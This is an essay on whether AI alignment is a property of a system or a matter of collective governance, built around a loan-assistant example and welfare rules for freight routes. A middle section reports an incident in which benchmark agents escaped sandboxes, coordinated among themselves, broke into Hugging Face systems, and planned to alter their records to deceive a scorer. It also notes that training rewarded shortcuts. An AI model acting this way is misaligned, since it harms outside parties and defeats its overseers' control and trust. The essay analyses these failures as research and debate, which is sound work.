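# Is AI alignment a property of AI systems or a problem of collective governance?

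## What alignment means and what is in dispute

AI alignment means making artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Researchers adopted the phrase in the mid-2010s to describe a concern about machines more capable than people. Engineers now also use it for the routine work of getting a chatbot to follow instructions. The usual definitions do not specify whose intentions count, which has led to a dispute over whether alignment is a feature that engineers can build into a system or a matter of who gets to decide what the system does.

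A hypothetical bank puts an AI assistant in charge of personal loan applications. Its instructions are to answer questions truthfully, apply the bank's credit rules, and offer each applicant the most profitable loan that the applicant is likely to accept. The assistant does all of this well and conceals nothing from the bank, and profits rise. Applicants who know what other lenders charge get the ordinary rate. Those who don't, many of them in districts with no other branch, take more expensive loans, and some fall behind on the payments. The managers have seen the figures and are satisfied. It is difficult to say whether this assistant is aligned.

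Whether the bank's loan assistant is aligned depends on what "aligned" means. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three things that researchers mean by alignment. In the first sense, an aligned system reliably carries out the tasks people give it, as the loan assistant does. In the second, a system is misaligned whenever its outputs, in the setting where it runs, create or worsen undesirable social trends, as the assistant's do. The third concerns highly capable future systems that might pursue goals of their own and take control from people, so it hardly applies to a loan assistant. Jha and colleagues observe that critics already use the second sense when they call a recommender system that maximises clicks misaligned with values such as truthfulness, even though it may do just what its designers wanted.

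### How developers steer a model, and for whom

A large language model starts out as a predictor of text. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a safety researcher's post about the word, gives the example of GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT. A user who typed in a list of English fruits with their French names, and stopped after "Apple", could expect the model to supply "Pomme", but the model did not follow plain instructions. Developers close that gap with further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. In another method, Constitutional AI, a model judges draft answers against a written list of principles, and those judgements become the training feedback. Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment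 Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that with either method the model has to generalise from a finite set of preferences or principles to situations that never came up in training. A business that builds on the finished model then adds its own instructions, as the bank did.

Each of these steps gives somebody a say. The developer writes the principles and recruits the people who compare answers, and the bank writes the instructions. The bank is the operator, the person or organisation on whose behalf the system acts. A principal is anyone whose goals the system is supposed to serve. The operator is the simplest case, but an applicant who believes the assistant is there to find a suitable loan assumes that applicants are principals too. A stakeholder is anyone whose interests the system affects, whether or not they have a say in it. Here the stakeholders include the applicants, the relatives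 who co-sign, and the shops where the borrowers would otherwise have spent the money.

Writers disagree about who counts as a principal and who is only a stakeholder, and much of the larger argument depends on this definition. LaCroix's *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) takes the term from economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent, and applies it to affected individuals as well as users, designers and companies. Under this definition, the loan applicants are principals whom the assistant serves badly, while under a narrower one they are outsiders whom it harms.

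### Property, relation, process

People who call a model "aligned" often speak as if alignment were a property of the model alone, which an engineer could measure and print in the documentation. The time a kettle takes to boil a litre of water is a property of this kind, because it doesn't depend on who owns the kettle.

Jha and colleagues start instead from the grammar of the word. Alignment is a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the term must say what is aligned and what it is aligned to. Similarly, we can't say whether a key fits until we know which lock is meant. LaCroix also wants users of the term to specify to what degree the system is aligned and by what standard.

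Alignment can still be a property of an AI system even if it is defined relative to something else. Fitting a particular lock is a property of a key, for example, and a locksmith can test for it. Defining alignment as trying to do what the operator wants similarly specifies what the system should be aligned with. A critic then has to argue that the operator is the wrong choice, or that no single choice is right, which is an ethical and political question that grammar can't settle.

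It also helps to name the target early. Großmann argues that if harm discovered afterwards counts as proof of misalignment, critics can apply the word to almost any failure and nobody can test the charge. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. It would reasonably have passed as aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If transformers later severely damaged society, the same system would count as misaligned under a test based on eventual consequences. In the loan case, likewise, the applicants' losses do not by themselves show that the assistant missed its target. A critic has to name a target first, such as fair dealing or the applicants' own interests, and explain why the assistant ought to have met it.

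*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, most of them from computer science, defines value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents. In one part of the process, people express their values and engineers turn these into something a system can act on. In the other, called calibration, people use feedback to find and correct mismatches. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues hold that without calibration, an aligned system will inevitably become misaligned, because values and circumstances change. Großmann adds that AI may itself cause such changes, since its wide use can shift the preferences by which people later judge it.

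McKinlay and colleagues, however, favoured papers on implementation, left those focused on governance for another analysis, and coded only 85 of the 172 in full. The process they describe therefore mostly involves a system and the people who teach it or work with it. The need to keep revising a system's aims does not settle who should revise them, since the bank could recalibrate its assistant every week by its own standards alone.

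### Welfare, claims and a say

Critics who call alignment a collective matter often make several complaints at once. LaCroix asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be sacrificed to align it. This question combines at least three separable ideas.

Collective welfare is how well off a whole group is, by some stated rule for combining its members' interests. The result depends heavily on the rule. The loan assistant may do well under a rule that adds up money, provided the extra profit lets the bank lend to more people, but probably not under one that gives special weight to the worst off.

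An applicant who paid too much has a grievance even if total welfare is high, so the issue is now the claims of particular groups rather than welfare. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, describe "social value misalignment", where a technology is out of line with fairness or with what a society wants from it. Their examples include facial analysis and healthcare tools that perform poorly for women and for non-white people, and they list credit among the areas where such systems can compound disadvantage. Those tools mostly inherit bias from their data, whereas nothing has malfunctioned in the lending case, which makes it harder to classify.

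Gabriel and Ghazavi also discuss an experiment that shows how far popular opinion and individual claims can diverge. The Moral Machine project gathered the intuitions of millions of people about moral trade-offs that self-driving cars may face. The answers differed between cultures, and respondents in poorer countries tended to give more weight to the lives of people of high status. A designer who tried to satisfy as many of those respondents as possible would have wronged road users of lower status.

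Governance concerns who decides and who can object. Public bodies and companies have written many ethics guidelines for AI, and according to Gabriel and Ghazavi these converge on much the same values, including transparency, fairness and privacy. But critics object that the people who wrote them do not represent the people whom AI affects, and this objection would stand even if every guideline were right. The bank's managers, for example, could cap its rates tomorrow without consulting anyone. That would meet the borrowers' grievance and leave them better off, but with no more say than before. Even a borrowers' council with real power might vote for rules that suit only its longest-standing members. An argument that people should have a say therefore does not show that having one will make them better off, which requires separate evidence.

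### How the word came to cover so much

The worry about alignment is older than the term. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), considered machines too fast for anyone to interrupt in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He warned that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In one of his examples, a bottle factory runs for maximum output until the unsold stock bankrupts its owner. In another, a machine learns from war games with badly chosen rules and wins on points at the cost of national survival. The victim is the owner who gave the order in the first example and a whole country in the second. Wiener's "we" covers both, but he did not ask what happens when the owner and the country want different things.

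*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. "Friendly AI" was Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for superintelligent agents that reliably act on human values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom preferred "the control problem", but neither name lasted. Yudkowsky thought "control" sounded adversarial, as though the system were already headed the wrong way and someone had to fight it. According to a recollection posted in answer to *When was the term AI alignment coined*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested "alignment" to MIRI in 2014. MIRI avoided "value alignment" because it feared people would think that learning human values was the whole problem.

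Researchers who adopted the word "alignment" defined it differently. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's 2014 research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein used "aligned with human interests" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. Yudkowsky soon gave a much wider definition on Arbital, an explainer website, describing alignment as the whole research topic of developing advanced machines so that running them has good results in the real world. The discussion under *A note on terminology*, a forum post on these usages, includes a sharp objection that this definition is too wide because it covers all useful work in AI ethics, including questions of distribution, and much of the work on making systems more capable. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, used the word more narrowly, for getting systems to try to do what people want, and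 later switched to "intent alignment".

Defining alignment by outcomes is therefore nearly as old as the term itself, though the people who first did so were thinking of superintelligence, not personal loans. The latest shift in meaning came from engineering practice. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* says that GPT-3 turned alignment into a practical problem almost overnight, and that AI researchers began to use the word for getting language models to do what people want. That usage doesn't distinguish a misaligned model from one that fails because it lacks the ability to do the task.

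### Words, causes and priorities

Given that history, a dispute about alignment may be a dispute about vocabulary. *A note on terminology* recommends keeping "AI alignment" for intent alignment alone. *AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposes the new words "aimability", for getting a system to do what its owner intends, whether good or bad, and "goalcraft", for choosing the goals that lead to the best outcomes. In these terms, the bank's assistant is highly aimable, but someone at the bank did the goalcraft badly. No experiment could refute either proposal, so what matters is whether people who adopt it understand each other better.

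Other claims in this dispute are about what causes harm, so evidence can count for or against them however anyone defines the terms. Großmann expects a major share of the damage from AI to come from interactions among systems, people and institutions, not only from individual systems that misbehave. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* raises the concern that AI systems may end up aligned with companies that fundamentally care about profit rather than people.

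People also disagree about what to work on first, and they can do so even when they accept all the same measurements of a model. Jha and colleagues give the example of hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false statements. A researcher who worries about misinformation has good reason to reduce it. One who worries about AI systems seizing control may object to that work because it makes the systems more competent without adding specific countermeasures.

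Views on these questions can be combined in different ways. Both *A note on terminology* and *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* favour a narrow meaning of "alignment", and both deny that alignment in that sense would be enough to make AI safe. *A note on terminology* argues for the narrow usage partly because a looser one makes intent alignment look like the only route to safety. Calling the applicants' losses "misalignment" also does not show that the remedy lies with engineers, since a legal ceiling on interest rates might do more for the applicants than any amount of retraining.

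### The four positions

On the system-property view, "aligned" describes an AI system, mainly what it is trying to do, and the bank's assistant is aligned. On the third-party view, serving the operator is one alignment problem and the effects on society are another, which the bank has not solved. A person can hold both views, because the third-party view includes the first problem and adds the second.

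The governance view treats alignment as fundamentally a question of who sets, checks and contests a system's aims. LaCroix gives it a structural definition based on the economics of delegation. The fair-process view holds that a system is aligned when it follows principles that affected people could accept as fairly chosen, so following only the bank's instructions or only the applicants' preferences is not enough. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but thinks it moves the difficulty from finding the right values to defining a fair process.

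## The view that alignment is a property of the AI system

The clearest statement of the system-property view is a definition that Paul Christiano published in April 2018. He wrote that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compared the AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. Christiano would call that assistant aligned with the employer, and he proposed using the word in the same way for an AI and its operator. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk, he called this condition "intent alignment" and described it as a property of the AI.

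The definition does not cover what is worth wanting, so the bank's loan assistant counts as aligned. On this view, someone who objects to the loans should raise the objection with the bank.

### Trying and succeeding

The sentence "A is trying to do what H wants" has two readings, which philosophers call *de re* and *de dicto*. Suppose A goes to buy apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. The sentence is false *de re* (about the thing), because A is trying to buy apples and H does not want apples. It is true *de dicto* (about what is said), because A is buying apples only as a way of doing whatever H wants. Christiano meant the *de dicto* reading, so this assistant is aligned but mistaken about what H wants. An assistant that bought oranges because the greengrocer had bribed it would not be aligned, even though H prefers oranges.

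An aligned system can make worse mistakes than this. It can misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect or not know that H would mind it, make moral errors, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. More knowledge would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one, because Christiano uses the word to describe only the assistant's motives. An aligned assistant also tries to do what H wants when deciding how to deal with its ignorance. Whether it should interrupt H to ask about the fruit depends on how much the choice matters, how confident it already is, and how annoying H would find the question.

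Christiano admitted that the definition was extremely imprecise. He thought it was a mistake to say that a machine is trying to achieve whatever objective its training optimised for. Evolution optimised human beings for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that people are trying to maximise their number of descendants. He found "what H wants" even more troublesome, and he counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. Even the narrowest definition in common use therefore leaves some of the difficulty about values inside the technical problem.

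Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, explained Christiano's definition as a way of dividing up the work. An older approach splits the problem into definition and optimisation, so researchers first specify the behaviour they want and then find a way to get it. Christiano's approach splits it into motivation and competence, so researchers first make a system that is trying to do what people want and then make it good enough to succeed. Shah preferred the second split because its two halves carry very different risks. A well-motivated system that lacks skill will make mistakes, but he thought it much less likely than a badly motivated one to cause something like human extinction. With the older split, a flaw in either the specification or the optimiser can be disastrous, so researchers have to solve both parts to avoid disaster.

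The split also connects alignment to the principal-agent problem in economics, which arises when the agent has its own interests and knows more than the principal about its actions. Bostrom distinguished two such problems in building a superintelligent machine, one between the project's sponsors and the people they hire, and another between the project and the machine. Christiano adopted the word "alignment" in 2017, after an email discussion in which Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested it as a name for the second problem. Christiano reasoned that this problem is solved if the agent really is trying to do what the principal wants.

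Employers mostly can't choose their employees' motives, so they rely on contracts, bonuses and supervision. A developer can hope to shape an AI system's motives directly, and Christiano's definition of alignment covers only this approach. Confining a machine with the wrong aims so that it can do no harm may be a sensible precaution, but he did not count it as alignment.

### The case for a narrow definition

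The argument for defining alignment so narrowly starts with the claim that if a capable system pursues an aim no person chose, its operator, its users and bystanders all lose, however much they disagree about other things. In the interview, Christiano gives the example of a system that aims for a future with a lot of paperclips, while people want human flourishing. The future is some compromise between the two, and if the machines are far more competent than people, it may be nearly all paperclips.

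He told Filan that such systems would resemble bad employees, except that there might be ten of them for every human being. They would be hard to dismiss because no other workforce would be nearly as efficient, and by the time people noticed that things were going badly, the machines might control the means of replacing them. By default, he expected a gradual loss of control more than a war. He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives orders to subordinates, finds that somehow nothing happens, and can't discover whom to hold accountable. He guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation.

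The claim that everyone loses does not always hold. Suppose the bank's assistant began offering every applicant the ordinary rate, against its instructions. It would be misaligned, but the applicants would be better off. Aims that nobody chose are reliably bad for everyone only if they are unrelated to what any of the affected people want, or if the system is too powerful for anyone to correct when its aims turn out badly. Christiano's examples meet both conditions, but many failures in today's products meet neither, and in those cases one has to look at who lost.

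Advocates of the narrow definition add that researchers can study this kind of failure before anyone has settled whose values should count. Researchers can find out whether an assistant buys fruit for H's sake or for the greengrocer's without a theory of what H ought to eat. The bank needs a system that tries to do what it is asked, and so would a borrowers' council that took over from the bank. This argument depends on the same methods working for any target, which critics dispute. It also overlooks that H may be a company whose departments want different things. Someone then has to decide what H wants before a machine can try to do it.

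A narrow problem is also easier to test. A researcher can put a system in a situation where ignoring its instructions would pay off, and record how often it ignores them. No comparable experiment exists for good results in the real world, which depend on laws, markets and events that may be years away. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, doubted that the narrow problem is as well defined as this suggests. If a system infers a person's goals from their behaviour but starts from bad assumptions about how people behave, it may infer goals unrelated to the real ones. One observer could describe it as trying to do what the user wants and getting it wrong, and another as trying to do something else. Kosoy concluded that intent alignment depends on both the program and how we interpret it. Shah granted that some cases are ambiguous, but thought most would be fairly clear to someone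 with all the information about the situation.

Treating alignment as a property of the AI system also keeps the word informative. Christiano disliked the proposal to call a system aligned if running it leads to good long-term outcomes, because alignment research would then include a good deal of physics. Under that definition, someone who worked out how to avoid a catastrophe in a high-energy experiment, and made sure the AI knew about it, would have made the AI more aligned. Großmann's complaint about judging alignment by its consequences applies here too, because nobody could use such a broad term to identify what went wrong.

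### Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, accepted that separating motivation from competence could be useful, but he objected to moving the competence problems out of "AI alignment". He considered some of them crucial and urgent, and he thought the move implied that they mattered less. Even when everyone in a conversation knew which definition was in use, he felt that using the word meant silently agreeing to Christiano's priorities.

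Dai pressed hardest on the corruption of human values. Machine-learning systems often fail in situations unlike their training, and he saw no reason to expect human judgement about values to be more reliable. An AI that sincerely wanted to help might give people power faster than their moral development could keep up. It might offer them something like a far stronger version of social media or video games, which parts of their minds could not resist. If someone asked it for moral guidance, it might give wrong but extremely persuasive arguments. In each case, the system is trying to do what its operator wants, so by Christiano's definition it is aligned and has made a mistake. Dai argued that such a mistake could make people lose most of what they care about.

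Christiano had originally written that he liked broader definitions less partly because they included many problems he considered much less urgent. He now said he should not have written this, and that it was bad to use a "definitional move" to raise or lower the priority of research by implication. He also granted that the choice of meaning was somewhat loaded, since the word already had momentum. He still kept his narrow definition. He argued that the narrow and broad problems were different, and that people who disagree about how much each one matters need separate names for them to have the disagreement. Dai was willing to call the narrow problem "AI motivation" and keep "alignment" for the broad one. Christiano preferred "beneficial AI" for the broad one, saying that most people who said "alignment" already meant the narrow problem.

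Shah and Dai disagreed about how far good motives would solve the remaining problems. Shah expected that a well-motivated system would easily realise that it should help people understand their own values, and that it should hold off on irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. Dai replied that nobody can tell which actions are high-impact in the relevant sense without already knowing what people value. Asking the human at every step might not help either, because the human's judgement might itself fail. In a later interview with Filan, Christiano said that a closely related danger scared him most among the early risks from AI other than misalignment. If AI changes how people think and talk about what they want, humanity may settle on values it would once have rejected. People would by then be content with those values, and there would be no outsider to say that something had gone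 wrong.

Dai raised another difficulty for the view that alignment is a property of a system. It involves a program that imitates a well-meaning person and can put questions to a superhuman question-answering machine. The imitation asks a careless question, and while answering it the machine starts to work towards something nobody wants. Shah at first called this a failure of competence, because the imitation did not know what its question would set off. When Dai asked about the two programs taken together, Shah said that their motivation had failed, if such a combination can be said to have one. Christiano answered that the combination is not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such questions. Dai concluded that intent alignment looks like a property of a system in a situation, and he asked when anyone could then call the system itself aligned.

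### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 tested the definition in practice. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how good its models were at hacking. In each task, an AI agent (a model that can take actions on a computer) has to break into a target program through one specified weakness. OpenAI ran the tests in sandboxes, which are closed-off environments, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents got out onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

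*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did and the reasons they gave. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and to more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

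On Christiano's definition, these agents were aligned if they were trying to do what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI wanted to know whether they could use the specified weakness. The instructions made this clear and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI's own technical report on the incident states that the agents "were not trying to do the task as OpenAI had intended", which is very nearly the negation of Christiano's definition. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be done, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway.

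Lack of skill can't explain this, since the agents broke into the production systems of an established technology company. An honest misunderstanding might explain it. If the agents had believed that OpenAI wanted a pass by any available means, they would have been in the position of the assistant who bought apples. Some early accounts favored this explanation. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered the work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

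The transcripts are evidence against that explanation. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the activity as unethical and outside the scope of their tasks, but continued anyway. At least a fifth of the agents in the sample were interested in altering their own records to hide from an automated scorer how they had obtained the answer. In the cases the investigators read, the agents wrote about deceiving the scorer but never about deceiving people. OpenAI had not set up the check the agents expected, so many of them could have passed days earlier by submitting an answer they had already worked out.

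The investigators acknowledged limits to this evidence. They inferred motives from written reasoning, which may not fully record what drives a model. There was too much text for them to read, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also could not run the main model. The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to steal, while Wijk and colleagues think most were mainly looking for information about how the scorer worked. OpenAI did not want them to do either, so the verdict on intent alignment is the same.

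OpenAI's training seems to have produced these aims, although nobody at OpenAI chose them. OpenAI reviewed the training records and found that models had repeatedly earned reward for getting round a task instead of doing it. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it, and scored well. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, on a page with no control for setting the time, and it took over the machine it was running on to change the clock entry. This behaviour became more common as training went on.

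### Whether anyone's values were in dispute

The attack seems to have served no one's interests. OpenAI lost the measurement it wanted, and the agents damaged its infrastructure. Hugging Face had intruders in its systems and lost control of private code. Strangers used the accounts of members of the public whose passwords had leaked onto the internet. People with almost any view about who should control AI could still want these agents to have stopped. Reaching that judgement didn't require weighing borrowers against shareholders or surveying the public about the break-in. The incident is therefore good evidence for the premise that some failures are bad for everyone, and it shows that such failures are no longer only hypothetical.

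The break-in is also close to the reverse of the loan case, because the agents did what no one wanted, including OpenAI. Closer obedience to instructions would have prevented the break-in but would do nothing for the borrowers. A definition that covered both cases would hide this difference, which matters to anyone deciding what to do next.

Values did matter in one respect, because someone has to decide which shortcuts are clever and which are cheating. OpenAI remarks that this line is difficult to draw in training because an unexpected shortcut is sometimes exactly what a developer wants from an intelligent agent. But breaking into another company's servers is clearly cheating.

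A critic can accept all this and still object that it blames the models too much. OpenAI had set some of the agents tasks that may have been impossible. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) have never been solved by any model, and these account for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The company gave some agents far more time to work than its products allow. It also had warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents passing messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal server, and responders found that someone had taken control of it. OpenAI replaced the server, fixed that vulnerability and restarted the tests on 7 July, but a new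 message board was running the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several signals. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side three days later, and told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. It also claims the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If that is right, ordinary supervision would have prevented the attack without any change to the models.

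Defenders of the system-property view reply that a sandbox that held, or an engineer who stopped the run in June, would have removed the agents' opportunity to attack without changing their aims. This is why Christiano distinguished alignment from putting a machine in a box. The agents' aims and poor supervision both contributed to the attack, and removing either might have prevented it. OpenAI's plan for preventing a repeat addresses both causes through changes to training, stronger isolation, wider monitoring and clearer rules about who may halt an experiment.

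Another finding in the same report is harder to reconcile with the view. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computer systems outside its task. In early experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. OpenAI has an interest in this result, which suggests that its products are safe, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it. But if it holds, the same trained model behaves far better in one setting than in another, and Dai's worry about systems and situations applies to a real case. Tests of the model alone would be a poor guide to how it will behave, and a good part of its alignment would depend on whoever chooses the setting.

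OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, the product of a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages between agents (how far the agents' number and coordination made things worse is a question about groups of agents). Yet METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants independent investigators to examine the most serious ones and establish which motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment gave rise to them. Investigators would begin with the agents' aims and soon reach the company's decisions, including the decision to test hacking skills with safeguards off, which put other firms at some risk without their knowledge or consent. OpenAI and Hugging Face could well disagree about how much risk OpenAI may impose on outsiders for such a test, and making the models more obedient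 to OpenAI would not settle that disagreement.

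## The view that alignment must count the effects on third parties

The risk that OpenAI's tests imposed on Hugging Face is what economists call an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) accounted for externalities by distinguishing two kinds of alignment. An AI system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It has social alignment when it pursues goals consistent with society's broader goals, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Korinek and Balwit complained that writers on alignment often fail to say which kind they mean.

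In their examples, the kind of alignment that fails can depend on the operator's state of mind. Ted builds a program that screens job applications. He leaves race out of the training data to avoid racial bias, but the program infers race from names, addresses and schools, and its decisions are biased anyway. Direct alignment has failed, because Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and discovers that it makes them much more politically polarised. If Mark is dismayed, direct alignment has failed again. If he doesn't mind and leaves the system running, social alignment has failed, even though the software and the damage are the same.

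If Mark is dismayed, he has a technical problem. He has to work out what he wants in enough detail, convey it to the system, and get the system to carry it out, and better engineering can help him do this. If he is indifferent, he already has what he wants, and better engineering would only give him more of it. Someone has to persuade, pay or stop him, which is why Korinek and Balwit assign the social problem to governance.

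Direct alignment is somewhat wider than Christiano's intent alignment. If Ted's program was trying to do what Ted wanted, Christiano would call it aligned even though it failed. Korinek and Balwit count a failure to carry out a goal as a failure of direct alignment, though they acknowledge that some researchers would not.

### A worked example

Suppose a freight company lets an AI agent choose its lorry routes. Option A runs through a town at night. It earns the company £10,000 and disturbs 1,000 residents, who each lose £20 worth of sleep. Option B keeps to the motorway, earns the company £6,000 and disturbs nobody.

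A directly aligned agent picks option A, because 10 is more than 6. But the residents together lose 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, so the total for everyone is 10 − 20 = −10 under A, compared with 6 under B. This can happen even when both the agent and the company know all about the noise.

Taxes are the classic remedy for externalities. If the town charges the company more than 4 for using option A, the company keeps less than 6, so B becomes more profitable for it. The agent then takes the motorway without being retrained. A charge of 20, the full cost to the residents, would make the company's accounts match the total. The residents could sue instead, but few people go to court over £20.

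The charge works only because the agent does what the company wants. Society imposes norms on the operator, and the operator passes them on to the system, a process Korinek and Balwit call social alignment by extension. This requires the operator to comply with the norms and the system to obey the operator. The threat of a fine would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were already ignoring what OpenAI wanted. Governing AI through its operators therefore requires direct alignment too.

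Option C, a short cut down a narrow lane, earns the company 30, but the vibration cracks the walls of ten cottages, at a cost of 2 (£2,000) each. Outsiders lose 20, as they do with option A, but the total is 30 − 20 = 10, which is higher than option B's 6. If the company is charged 20 for either A or C, it still keeps 10 by choosing C. The charge therefore works as economists intend, but ten households still end up with cracked walls.

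Each of the cottage owners loses a hundred times as much as a resident kept awake by option A, for a gain that goes to someone else. If the company paid the 20 to them instead of to the town, they would be no poorer, and the company would still do better than on the motorway. Korinek and Balwit point out that governments can pass on the revenue from such taxes to the people who bear the harm. The owners might still object that nobody asked them first. If they had lost something that money can't replace, such as their privacy, a payment would not fully answer their complaint. With option A, the company could not fully compensate the residents, because it would have to pay them 20 from a gain of 10.

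### Adding up gains and losses

A social welfare function is a rule that scores each option by how good it is for society. Korinek and Balwit describe two well-known ones, the plain sum, in which everybody counts equally, and the maximin rule, in which only the worst-off person's welfare counts. One can also use a weighted sum, in which some people's losses count more than others'. The table applies these rules to the three routes, and the weighted sum multiplies outsiders' losses by 1.5. For the maximin rule, it assumes that everyone, including the company's owner, starts with 100.

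| Rule | Option A | Option B | Option C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's gain only | 10 | 6 | 30 | C, A, B |
| Plain sum | −10 | 6 | 10 | C, B, A |
| Weighted sum | −20 | 6 | 0 | B, C, A |
| Maximin | 99.98 | 100 | 98 | B, A, C |

The choice between B and C depends on the weight. B wins if a pound lost by an outsider counts for more than £1.20 gained by the company, and C wins if it counts for less. One reason to set the weight above one is that £2,000 probably matters more to a cottage owner than to a freight company. A weight of zero gives the ranking that a directly aligned agent would use for a company that cares only about its profits.

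The maximin rule seems to protect the cottage owners only because everyone started equal. If the company's owner starts with 50 and everybody else with 100, he is the worst-off person under every option, and the rule ranks option C first because it leaves him with 80 instead of 60 or 56. The rule depends only on how well off people are, whereas the cottage owners are complaining about what somebody did to them. Korinek and Balwit acknowledge that welfare functions may miss ethical considerations other than consequences. They expect the idea of a welfare function to appeal to AI developers, who are used to training systems to maximise a number, and warn that imposing a bad one will do harm even with the best intentions.

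They also doubt that society could rank every option, since people disagree and no voting method reliably combines their rankings into a consistent one. They settle for a partial ordering, which contains only the comparisons on which society generally agrees. A system is socially aligned if its choices fit this ordering, and misaligned if they contradict it. Most people would presumably agree that B is better than A, but they might well disagree about B and C. An agent that picks A is then socially misaligned, while an agent that picks C is not, so the definition does not help the cottage owners.

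Korinek and Balwit suggest that near-universal agreement may be enough to establish a social preference. Ten cottage owners are only 1 per cent of a town of 1,000, so if everyone else likes the cheaper deliveries, option C could become the socially aligned choice even if everyone it harms objects. Rights are a common protection against this. Korinek and Balwit see human rights, and the rights in the European Union's data protection law, as a way for societies to write down the preferences they share while leaving other choices open. A right not to have one's house damaged would rule out option C unless the owners consented.

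Some externalities need no remedy. When a company's AI system wins customers from a rival, the rival loses money without having had a say. Korinek and Balwit still count the system as socially aligned if it obeys the law, because societies accept competition that benefits consumers. They are more concerned about automation that destroys jobs and lowers wages, which they would consider taxing but not banning. When wages fall, an employer gains much of what the workers lose, so simply adding up everyone's gains and losses may show little change, even if the change is large once more weight is given to the badly off.

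The bank's loan assistant doesn't fit this scheme very well. Korinek and Balwit say that an externality exists when a system affects people without their agreement and without compensation, but the borrowers agreed to their loans. They also count unfair discrimination and sales on false pretexts as externalities, but the assistant told no lies, and it set prices by what it expected each applicant to accept. The shops where the borrowers would otherwise have spent the money are third parties in the strict sense, yet the borrowers have the stronger complaint. One could reply that the borrowers had no part in choosing the rule behind the price they accepted, but the same is true of customers almost everywhere. The distinction between insiders and outsiders therefore does not reliably identify the people with the strongest complaint.

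### Existing norms and new ones

Laws and customs already constrain the people and companies that run AI systems, and so indirectly constrain the systems. A civilian may not kill, for example, and therefore may not program a robot to kill. When an operator breaks such a norm, the remedy is to enforce it. Korinek and Balwit distinguish this from the harm that arises when AI makes something possible that no norm yet covers. Surveillance used to require so much labour that governments reserved it for a few important targets, and a law against watching everybody would have been redundant. AI greatly reduced the labour required, so people now need legal protection from mass surveillance.

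Legislators can ban an activity whose harms outweigh its benefits, and tax one that is useful but overdone. They can also set minimum standards or give injured people the right to sue. Pressure from employees, customers and shareholders can help too, although Korinek and Balwit think such informal norms affect a corporation only through the people in it.

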